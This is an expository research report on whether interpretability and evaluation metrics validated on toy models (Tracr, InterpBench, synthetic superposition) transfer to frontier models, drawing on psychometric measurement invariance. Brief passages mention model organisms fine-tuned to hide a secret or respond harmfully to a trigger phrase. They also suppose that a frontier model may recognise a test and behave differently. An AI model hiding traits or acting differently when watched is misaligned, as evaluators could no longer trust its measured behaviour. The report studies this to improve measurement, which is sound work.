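# Whether interpretability and evaluation metrics validated on toy models keep their meaning in frontier models

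## What a toy model is and what gets calibrated on it

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes internally, and evaluation researchers try to measure what it can do or tends to do. Both depend on metrics, numbers that estimate properties nobody can observe directly. These metrics are hard to check on a large trained model because nobody knows the properties' true values. Researchers therefore often check a metric first on a toy model, a small or artificial system for which they know the true value, called the ground truth, because they built it in or can compute it. If the metric tracks the ground truth there, they use it on frontier models, the most capable large models of the day.

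Inferring the property from the score in a frontier model assumes that the two are related in the same way as in the toy model, and results from the toy model alone can't show that this is true.

A thermometer calibrated in water can give a wrong reading in hot oil. The property of interest, the *construct*, is temperature, and the *metric* is the height of the mercury. *Calibration* is the relation between the two, which the maker finds by putting the thermometer in melting ice and then in boiling water, and marking the glass at 0 °C and 100 °C. If a cook puts the thermometer in frying oil and waits long enough, the mercury reaches the oil's temperature and the marks still hold. But oil heats the glass more slowly than water does, so a cook who waits only as long as was needed in water will read too low a temperature. Frying oil at 180 °C is also beyond the range the maker checked. The cook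 needs what psychometricians, who design tests of mental traits, call *measurement invariance*. This means that things equal on the construct get the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

### Activations, features and circuits

Many of the metrics in this report start from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token of text (a word or part of one) has a list of activations called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, so we can talk about directions in that space.

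A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as a sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. This assumption does not always hold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples and treats the assumption as a useful approximation for some settings.

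*Superposition* means that a network holds more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, interference is rare and does little harm. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can have other causes.

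A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to undo the packing by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*, and researchers hope the latents match the model's own features. The standard version is trained to minimise $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rewritten version, $z$ lists the strengths of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty that keeps most of those strengths at zero. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the activations. Researchers use its accuracy at a given layer as a proxy for how far that layer represents the property.

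A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components and connections thought to produce one behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers *ablate* components, which means overwriting their activations, and measure how the output changes. They can replace a component's activations with zeros (zero ablation), its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or its activations on another input (an interchange intervention). A circuit is *faithful* to the extent that it reproduces the whole model's output when researchers ablate everything else.

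### Systems with a known answer

The most artificial approach is to do without a language model and make up the features. Elhage and colleagues generated input vectors in which every entry is a feature, equal to zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A tiny network squeezes the $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

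ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how sparse they are. If the features are dense, it stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

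In the toy model, the researcher knows which features exist, when each is active, and which direction the network gave it (a column of $W$). The stored features are easy to count, since a stored feature's column has a length near 1 and a dropped one's is near 0. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses that count to measure features per dimension as $\|W\|_F^2/N$, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same set-up to separate partial representation, where the network drops some features, from full representation. In a language model nobody has $W$, so any such count depends on an estimate of what the features are.

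Almost everything else about the set-up is unrealistic. In the basic version, the features are independent and equally sparse, and the network only has to reproduce them. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the neat geometry was partly specific to the toy model. Other researchers sample synthetic activations directly instead of training a tiny network. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) mix 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, with correlations and a hierarchy among the features. They offer this as a minimum test, because a sparse autoencoder that fails when features are directions by construction is unlikely to work in a real model. They also say they do not know how many features, or how much correlation and hierarchy, would be realistic for a language model.

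Compiled transformers are a step closer to real models because they compute something. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language in which operations on single positions correspond to MLP layers and operations that move information between positions correspond to attention heads. The compiler converts the program into a graph, works out which values each variable can take, turns each operation into a hand-built block and assigns the blocks to layers. It then gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and writes out the weights.

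Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input x, a, c, x, the first MLP layer writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into a dimension labelled `is_x`. An attention head then averages those values over the positions up to the current one and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into another dimension. All 14 dimensions of the residual stream are labelled, which allows precise tests of a metric. For example, a probe for `is_x` would score perfectly on the input layer, before the model has computed `is_x`, because the input code for the token "x" carries the same information. Anyone who knows the program can see that the probe's accuracy does not show that the model has computed the variable.

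Compiled models are unrealistic. Most of their weights and activations are exactly zero, their features align with the axes, and they output a definite answer where a language model outputs probabilities. Lindner and colleagues tried to fix some of this by training a compression of the residual stream. The counting model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss. A sorting model also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs drifted to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. It now encoded each token's target position as a single number instead of a set of on/off dimensions. After compression, they therefore no longer had the exact ground truth. They advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

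Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, kept the compiled program as an answer key and trained a more ordinary transformer to match it. Their collection has 86 such models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. The training method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), first assigns each component of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new one, which has attention heads to spare. Training then repeats three steps on pairs of inputs, a base and a source:

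1. Pick a component of the compiled model. Run both models on the base input, but overwrite that component, and its counterpart in the new model, with the values it takes on the source input. Adjust the new model's weights so that the two outputs agree.
2. Pick a component of the new model that has no counterpart. Overwrite it in the same way, and adjust the weights so that the output stays correct for the base input.
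3. Run the new model on the base input untouched, and adjust the weights towards the correct answer.

An older method lacked step 2. Without it, a network trained to compute $3x+2$ can give the right output on every input and pass every swap on its assigned component while other components still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example.

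The resulting weights look much like those of a normally trained model, and the researcher knows which components perform the task. That knowledge is limited, though, because Step 2 only pushes the spare components to be constant on the task's inputs, so one of them can still add a constant that the rest of the model relies on. Zero ablation deletes that constant, while swaps and mean ablation preserve it. In one of the main models, zeroing the median out-of-circuit component changed the output 75% of the time, while swaps on such components practically never did. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable anyway. The recipe also does not always work. When Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied SIIT to 30 further programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, only 8 of the models passed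 their check.

These models are also tiny, and each performs a single task. The one built on a circuit from the research literature has six layers and 64 dimensions. The models have too few features for researchers to learn much about sparse autoencoders from them. Their gradients are also very small, apparently because the models were trained to perfection, and this may explain why some gradient-based circuit-finding methods did badly on them.

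Such benchmarks are usually used to argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in the benchmark will not find one in a state-of-the-art language model. Gupta and colleagues call their version of this argument a "worst-case analysis", though the benchmark is really an easy case. The argument gives a reason to distrust a method that fails, but not to trust one that succeeds. If the small gradients did hurt those methods, even the distrust may be misplaced.

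In practice, researchers want the positive inference too. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 InterpBench models, whose programs supply the answers, to test an AI agent that explains circuits. With the best underlying model, the agent described the task correctly for 83% of them. They then tried it on an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a normally trained model with 8 billion parameters, and judged 8 of 10 component explanations correct. Other researchers had identified that circuit through analysis, and no program supplied the answers.

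When a small model has been trained in the ordinary way, researchers can only learn how it works by analyzing it by hand. A standard case is a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and that researchers understood it only in retrospect. They know the task, the data and every weight exactly, but their account of the mechanism could be wrong or incomplete. One good check is to replace components with a hand-written version of what they supposedly compute. Lindner and colleagues note that this can even improve performance on modular addition.

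Other hand-made answers are less reliable. Researchers have often used a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), which picks out the indirect object of a sentence, as ground truth for circuit-finding tools. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of its components and found that some outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. The circuit leaves out the first MLP layer because its discoverers had not studied that layer, yet overwriting it changed the output 99.9% of the time. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

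The least artificial option starts with a larger language model and adds the known answer afterwards. Researchers fine-tune the model (train it further on a small, chosen dataset) until it has some trait, such as a secret it will not admit to or a harmful response to a trigger phrase. Then they test whether a detection method finds the trait. Researchers call these models "model organisms", a term from biology. They know exactly what training data they added and can confirm the behaviour by testing, but they do not know how the model produces it. They can therefore use the model to check a score for whether the trait is present, but not a score for how well a tool has recovered the mechanism. The trait's origin is unrealistic because it comes from brief training on a narrow dataset, and a trait that developed over ordinary training may be represented differently in the network.

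### How a large model may differ

The toy model in SynthSAEBench has about 21 features per dimension, whereas a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, would have more than 400,000 if it held a billion features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the features would still overlap by a similar amount, with an average cosine of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour, because a space with more dimensions has more room. This is reassuring if overlap is what disturbs the score and if a billion is roughly the right number of features, but nobody knows the actual number.

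Features in real text also occur together. A sentence about a golden retriever is about a dog and about an animal. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few latents, and it can use one fewer on golden retrievers if its "golden retriever" latent also includes the "dog" direction, because the "dog" latent then does not need to activate. Barez and colleagues describe this as feature absorption. Absorption has no benefit when features are independent, so calibrating a metric on independent features would not show whether the metric detects it.

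Large models may also have several mechanisms for one job. In the "hydra effect", other components compensate for the one that an experimenter ablates, so an important component can still get an ablation score near zero. SIIT discourages such backups by design, because training penalises the new model if a backup keeps its output from changing as the compiled model's does in step 1. By contrast, the Llama-3-8B circuit that Khan and colleagues examined includes causally redundant components.

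For behavioural scores, the most important difference between toy and frontier models may be the ability to recognise a test. A transformer that counts the letter "x" cannot represent whether someone is testing it, but a frontier model may detect this from the wording or setting of a prompt, and may then behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Its score would then depend partly on how much the prompt looks like a test, and calibration on the counting model could not reveal that dependence.

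## How measurement invariance is defined and tested

In 1993 the psychometrician William Meredith defined measurement invariance as a condition on probability distributions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper against giving AI systems psychological tests made for people, write it as

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\; g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every score, every construct level $y$ and every group $g$. Here $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the construct and $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words, anyone who already knows a test-taker's level on the construct learns nothing more about its likely score by finding out its group. Scores may still contain random error. But if a toy model and a frontier model both stand at 0.5 on the construct, their scores must have the same average, the same spread and the same chance of an extreme value.

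Two groups can meet this condition and still have very different average scores, because one may have more of the construct. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) explains that invariance makes scores comparable, not equal. Equal averages also don't show that invariance holds. Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality test with answers from 1 to 5, on which human averages in one sample lay between 2.89 and 3.66. Such tests reverse the scoring of some items, so a respondent who answers 5 to everything scores 5 on some items and 1 on others, and can average near 3. A language model that answered 5 to every item regardless of its content could therefore match the human average.

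### The factor model and the levels of invariance

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, calls the full condition too restrictive and hard to evaluate, and researchers usually test parts of it with a linear model:

$$x = \nu + \lambda\,\xi + \varepsilon$$

The *intercept* $\nu$ is the expected score when the construct is zero, the *loading* $\lambda$ is the change in score when the construct rises by one unit, and $\varepsilon$ is error. A test normally has several items, each with its own intercept and loading. In an example from Leitgöb and colleagues, the construct is attitude toward immigration, and people in Germany and the United States rate three statements: that their country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come.

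Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds an equality to the one before.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which construct | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the construct varies with something else, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the groups' averages on the construct |
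| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as for scalar invariance |

Equal loadings mean that one unit of the construct corresponds to the same number of points in every group. Researchers can then compare how much attitudes change per year of age in the two countries, since an intercept cancels out of any difference between two people in the same country. Comparing the countries' averages requires scalar invariance, because the intercepts may differ between countries. If Germans rate a statement half a point higher than Americans with the same attitude, perhaps because the translation is milder, the German average will be half a point too high.

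Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies skip the strict level, because unequal error does not bias comparisons of averages. Skipping it is less safe when items have only two outcomes, as they do in many AI evaluations. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter* that scalar invariance is enough to compare construct averages when items have several ordered answers, but not when they have two.

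Unequal error also matters for decisions about individuals. Suppose two candidates from different groups have the same true level, slightly below the pass mark of a selection test. The candidate whose group has noisier scores is more likely to pass by luck. According to Sočan, Meredith saw this problem and concluded that comparing individuals requires strict invariance.

### One score, two meanings

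Suppose researchers calibrate a metric on toy models and find an intercept of 0.2 and a loading of 0.6. A toy model that scores 0.5 then has a construct level of $(0.5-0.2)/0.6 = 0.5$. In large models, though the researchers don't know it, the intercept is 0.5 and the loading is 0.2. A large model that scores 0.5 therefore has a construct level of $(0.5-0.5)/0.2 = 0$, but the researchers assign it a level of 0.5 because they use the toy-model values.

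The size and direction of the mistake depend on the model:

| True level in a large model | Expected score | Level inferred from the toy calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The inferred level is correct when the true level is 0.75, too high when the true level is lower, and too low when it is higher. Large models that span the whole range from 0 to 1 appear to span only a third of it. Their order is preserved because the loading is still positive, but noise makes it harder to detect. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.5 on the construct moves the score by three standard deviations in toy models and by only one in large models.

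In a milder case, the loading stays at 0.6 and only the intercept moves, from 0.2 to 0.5. A large model that scores 0.5 still has a construct level of zero, but the toy calibration now overstates every large model's level by $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. This is metric invariance without scalar invariance. Two large models whose scores differ by 0.12 still differ by 0.2 on the construct, so researchers could use the metric to check whether a new training method had increased it, but not to decide whether a large model has the construct at all or has more of it than a toy model.

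Scalar invariance would remove both errors, yet it still would not guarantee that equal scores point to equal levels. Meredith's definition runs from the construct to the score, whereas a researcher with a frontier model has the score and wants the construct. Sočan works out the reverse inference for the linear model. Let $\omega$ be the reliability of the score, the share of its variance that comes from the construct. The best estimate of a test-taker's level is then

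$$\omega \cdot \frac{x-\nu}{\lambda} + (1-\omega)\cdot(\text{the group's average level})$$

A calibrated estimate of a model's level on the construct is pulled toward the average of its group. Suppose a toy model and a large model both score 0.5, and both groups have the toy intercept and loading and a reliability of 0.7. If toy models average 0.5 on the construct and large models average 0.9, the estimate is 0.5 for the toy model but $0.7\times0.5 + 0.3\times0.9 = 0.62$ for the large one, because a low score in a group with a high average is more likely to come from bad luck. Equal scores imply equal expected levels only if the groups also have the same average and the same reliability.

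Even when scalar invariance holds, the same score can imply different trait levels in groups with different averages. In human data this error is often small. Sočan reanalysed data from a ten-item resilience questionnaire, scored from 0 to 40, that met the standard for scalar invariance between people with more and less education. The more educated group averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher, and its scores were slightly less reliable (0.79 against 0.84). The resilience levels implied by the same score differed between the groups by more than 0.2 standard deviations only at scores of 12 or below. The error disappears if the reliability is 1, but otherwise it grows in proportion to the difference in averages, and toy and frontier models could differ by much more than two groups of survey respondents do.

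### Testing the levels

The usual test is multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis, which Karl Jöreskog introduced in 1971. The loadings are estimated from how the items vary together. If two items both depend strongly on the construct, people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. Researchers first fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts in each group. If the model fits, configural invariance holds. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups and check how much worse the fit becomes. If it is only slightly worse, they do the same with the intercepts.

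Researchers used to judge whether the loss of fit was small with a chi-square significance test, but in large samples this test flags even trivial differences. They now mostly look at changes in fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and equals 1 for a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and equals 0 for a perfect fit. Under a common rule, which Chen proposed in 2007, the added constraint is acceptable if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015.

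Scalar invariance often fails in real data. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, tested questions about social and political trust from the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. The chi-square test rejected both metric and scalar invariance across countries. Chen's cutoffs gave some support for metric invariance and none for scalar. Each kind of trust had only three items, too few to test the configural model for one kind alone, so Bratt combined both kinds in one model. Because the method needs several items, it cannot test a metric that produces only one number per system.

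When invariance fails, researchers want to know which items are responsible. An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if members of two groups who are matched on the construct tend to answer it differently. One way to find it is to add the group to the equation for each item:

$$x = \nu + \lambda\,\xi + \beta\,g + \varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If $\beta$ is not zero, the item favours one group by the same amount at every level of the construct. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF, and it corresponds to the intercept shift in the milder case above. If the loading differs between groups, the gap between them changes with the level of the construct, and the equation captures this only if researchers add a group-by-construct interaction term. Leitgöb and colleagues note that this approach needs smaller samples than the multiple-group analysis.

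A test may still be usable if a few of its items work differently across groups. Under *partial invariance*, researchers let those items have their own loadings and intercepts in each group and rely on the rest to make the groups comparable. A common minimum is two items with equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a few studies that found this insufficient and a later simulation study that found it sufficient under various conditions.

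*Approximate invariance* does not require parameters to be exactly equal across groups. In the Bayesian version, researchers assume in advance that the differences are small, for instance that they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.01, so most should be within 0.2 of zero. This works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. But when one parameter deviates strongly, the assumption pulls its estimate toward the average and distorts the estimates of the parameters that really are equal. The *alignment* method instead assumes that most parameters are equal and a few are not. It attributes as much of the difference in scores as possible to the construct and treats the rest as non-invariance. Its inventors first suggested that comparisons are usually safe if no more than 20% of the parameters differ, and later allowed more.

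In Bratt's trust data, fewer than 20% of the parameters differed across countries for social trust, and between 20% and 41% for political trust. In France, the method repeatedly flagged the item on whether people are fair, and in Finland, the item on trust in the legal system. Many of the other flags changed from one survey round to the next, even among the 12 countries that took part in every round. Many of the items flagged in a single sample may therefore be due to chance.

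### Anchors

All these methods share a basic ambiguity. A group's average score on an item is its intercept plus the loading times the group's average level of the construct. If the loading is 0.6 and one group's average score is 0.3 higher than another's, its intercept could be 0.3 higher or its average level of the construct could be 0.5 higher, and more data of the same kind will not show which.

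Adding items helps only if researchers know something about at least one of them. Suppose three items all have the toy intercept of 0.2 and loading of 0.6, and toy models average 0.5 on each. Large models average 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Perhaps the two groups have the same level of the construct, and the first two items have become easier for large models. Or perhaps large models have 0.5 more of the construct, and the third item has become harder for them. Both explanations fit the averages exactly. Researchers can tell which is right if they have an *anchor*, an item known to behave alike in both groups. If the third item is the anchor, the groups have the same level, but if the first is, large models have the higher level. Without an anchor, the alignment method would select the second explanation because only one item deviates, which assumes that non-invariance is usually limited to a few items.

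If large models average 0.8 on all three items, scalar invariance fits perfectly, and the analysis estimates that large models have more of the construct, even if every intercept has moved and the construct has not. The scores cannot distinguish these two explanations, so the test would miss the failure of invariance. Loadings have the same problem. If every loading falls to a third of its old value, the items still vary together in the same pattern, so an analysis that holds the loadings equal can still fit by estimating that large models differ less from one another on the construct.

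The worked example could therefore pass the standard test. Suppose that every item in a battery has an intercept of 0.2 and a loading of 0.6 in toy models, and an intercept of 0.5 and a loading of 0.2 in large ones. A measurement model that uses the same intercepts and loadings for both groups reproduces the large models' scores exactly if it replaces each true level $c$ with $0.5 + c/3$. A large model with a true level of zero again gets an estimated level of 0.5. The test misses this because it detects items that change relative to one another, and here all the items changed in the same way.

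Bratt's survey data contain such a change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in one round switched from interviews to self-completed questionnaires. This probably lowers reported trust, because people may give more socially desirable answers to an interviewer. Yet in that round, as in all the others, fewer than 20% of the parameters for social trust differed across countries. Bratt concludes that measurement invariance does not guarantee equivalent measurement.

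The missing information has to come from outside the scores. For toy and frontier models, one source would be large systems in which researchers have set the level of the construct. The average score of large systems built to lack the construct, known as null controls, directly estimates the intercept for large models. Estimating the loading also requires large systems with a different known level of the construct.

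### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

Some social scientists think their field overstates the importance of these tests. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that much non-invariance comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points. When a country's average is close to the top of a scale, most answers fall near that end and have little room to vary. Items that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly, so their loadings are low. A factor analysis then shows non-invariance even if people in every country understand the questions the same way. Welzel and colleagues also report that non-invariance did not affect how their constructs related to other variables, and they would judge a measure by those relations.

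They also question the factor model. It is *reflective*, meaning that the construct causes the answers, so the items should correlate. In a *formative* measure, the items add up to the construct and need not correlate. In Bratt's example, a survey can measure alcohol consumption by summing the units of beer, wine and spirits a person drinks, whether or not beer drinkers also drink wine.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative, and that versions of factor analysis for ordered categories can handle answers near the end of a scale. Their third objection, the most important for AI metrics, is that a correlation with another variable can validate a score across groups only if the score is already comparable across them, so such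 validation assumes what it is supposed to establish. In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer and colleagues (2023) agree that a narrow use of factor analysis can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but they use simulations and survey data to argue that biased scores can still show the expected correlations. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) respond in *Against the Mainstream*, where they offer a mathematical proof that differences in group averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

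Welzel, who created an index of "emancipative values" for international surveys, has a stake in the outcome. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values for language models, builds on that index. It cites an analysis by Sokolov in which the index was not invariant across countries, except for its questions on personal choices, such as abortion.

Bratt's results give the critics some support. Simple country averages of the trust items correlated at 0.98 or higher with estimates from the alignment method, which corrects for non-invariance. The averages would have been good enough for ranking countries on trust, though their confidence intervals were too narrow. Welzel and colleagues attribute such agreement to averaging over many people, which removes random error. Bratt points out that averaging does not remove systematic error, such as a shifted intercept.

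The argument about fixed end points also applies to AI, where many metrics run from 0 to 1. If large models score close to 1 on a metric, its loading will probably be lower for those models, which doesn't necessarily mean that it has begun to measure something else. But whatever the cause, using the toy calibration to convert scores into levels of the construct will give wrong results. To use Welzel's alternative, researchers would need some other variable that they know depends on the construct in frontier models.

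How strictly to require invariance also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace invariance testing to concerns about fairness when institutions use tests to select individuals, and argue that it rarely suits research that compares cultures. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on their paper, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison but questions their proposal to validate scores through country-level correlations. Deciding whether a particular model is safe to release is much more like selecting an individual than surveying countries. The case for a demanding standard is strongest for such decisions because the error in a single score matters.

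### When the test-takers are models

Psychologists can't observe the construct in any of the groups they compare, but a researcher who calibrates a metric on toy models knows the construct's level in those models and can find their intercept and loading by plotting scores against the known levels. For large models the researcher has only the scores, and one metric applied to a set of them yields just an average and a variance. These two statistics can't determine the linear model's five unknowns: the intercept, the loading, the error variance, and the average and variance of the construct. Taking the first three from the toy models lets the researcher solve for the other two, but this requires assuming strict invariance.

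Factor analysis of several metrics would require many independent models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many derive from very few pretrained models. Two fine-tuned versions of the same model are more closely related than two random members of a population would be, and it is unclear what the population would be. Toy models have the same problem. The InterpBench models, for example, share one training recipe, so their intercept and loading may be specific to that recipe.

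Didenko and colleagues report that standard corrections for related observations need about 50 independent clusters. With 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Running the same model more often does not help. The researchers gave most of their models 225 items 30 times each, at a setting where a model's answers hardly vary, so treating the 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adds that providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, so repeated runs under one name may not all test the same version.

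Invariance can also fail among large models. Sühr and colleagues use the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on legal questions would raise its overall score, but nobody would say it had raised the model's general intelligence. If general intelligence is the construct, the law items would have a higher intercept for that model than for others. Lin therefore advises that comparisons between models, or between versions of one model, may need their own invariance check before anyone interprets a difference in scores as a difference in the construct.

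Toy and frontier models may not overlap on the construct. Suppose a score equals the square of the construct in both groups, so that Meredith's condition holds exactly. If toy models range from 0 to 0.4 on the construct, a straight line through the ends of that range has a slope of 0.4. If frontier models range from 0.6 to 1, their line has a slope of 1.6. Even with the true levels as input, a linear analysis would estimate a loading four times as high in frontier models, although the same curve relates construct to score in both groups. Someone using the toy line would convert a frontier model's score of 0.81 into a level of about 2, when the true level is 0.9 and the maximum is 1.

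A real change of meaning would look the same as a curve. To tell them apart, researchers need toy and large models at the same level of the construct, and this example has none. Unlike psychologists, however, they can alter the test-takers. Sühr and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on the test task before comparing them, to even out what they know. Researchers could similarly try to lower the construct in a large model, by fine-tuning it or ablating components, until its range meets that of the toy models. They would still have to show that the intervention had changed the construct but not the intercept or loading.

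## Invariance tests already run on language models

Most formal invariance tests on language models examine questionnaires that psychologists calibrated on people and researchers then gave to models. These tests compare people with models rather than small models with large ones, so the results can't show whether a metric keeps its meaning as models grow. They do show that scores can look normal after a calibration has failed, and how the usual statistics behave on respondents that psychometricians didn't have in mind.

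### Personality questionnaires

The most popular personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In 2023 Dorner, Sühr and colleagues gave one of them, the BFI-2, to language models. Contreras (2026) summarises this and later work in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The models tended to agree with statements whatever their content, the items for one trait did not cluster together as they do in people, and the five-factor model fitted badly. Yet internal consistency, usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, was high. Alpha rises towards 1 as a scale's items correlate more strongly, and researchers often take a high value as a sign that the items measure the same construct.

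Sühr and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire item about being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, its standardised loading on openness is 0.60. They gave the whole questionnaire 100 times to GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, and estimated the loadings from the differences between runs. The item's loading on openness was 0.25, about the same size as its loadings on neuroticism (0.24) and conscientiousness (−0.21). Openness therefore explains 36% of the item's variance in people and 6% in GPT-4 (the squared loadings). They had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 never varied its answers to them.

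This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a standardised loading depends on how much the respondents differ on the construct as well as on how strongly the construct affects answers to the item. If 100 runs of one model barely differ in openness, the loading will be low even if the item works as it does in people. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating runs as a population is disputable, but report that invariance also failed when researchers increased the variation by assigning the model personas or randomising its first answer.

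Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, instead counted each model as one respondent. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Of the models, 46 were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4.

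Their test relies on reverse-keyed items. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, because agreement indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. They model an answer as

$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ is the respondent's trait level, and $k$ is 1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The term $b$ is a response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale regardless of content. A respondent's average answer is then $\theta + b$ on forward-keyed items and $2m - \theta + b$ on reverse-keyed ones. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of these two averages across respondents is

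$$\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

The sign of the correlation therefore shows whether respondents differ more in bias or in the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, two unbiased respondents with trait levels of 4 and 2 average 4 and 2 on the forward-keyed items, and 2 and 4 on the reverse-keyed items, so the correlation is negative. If both respondents instead have a trait level of 3, but biases of +1 and −1, the first averages 4 on both kinds of item and the second averages 2 on both, so the correlation is positive.

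Meyer and colleagues found correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, depending on the trait, and between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. Under their equation, bias accounts for 9–16% of the systematic differences between people and 81–90% of those between models. Excluding five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items still left correlations between +0.55 and +0.74. The biases ran in both directions, so a general habit of agreeing does not explain them. A positive correlation can't show that models have no traits, because its sign depends on which of two variances is larger. It would also be positive if models had stable traits but differed little in them.

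Forward-keyed items alone would not distinguish the two pairs, because the respondents in each pair would average 4 and 2. This is the same anchor problem, and reverse-keyed items help with it because trait and bias move scores on them in opposite directions.

Response bias also explains the high internal consistency. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, including tests of risk-taking. Models had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 where nearly all items were forward-keyed, but the average correlation between items fell to about zero where the keying was balanced. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the consistency of models' answers, compared with −0.41 for people. Choice tasks were no better than questionnaires, because a model may prefer option B whether or not B is the risky one.

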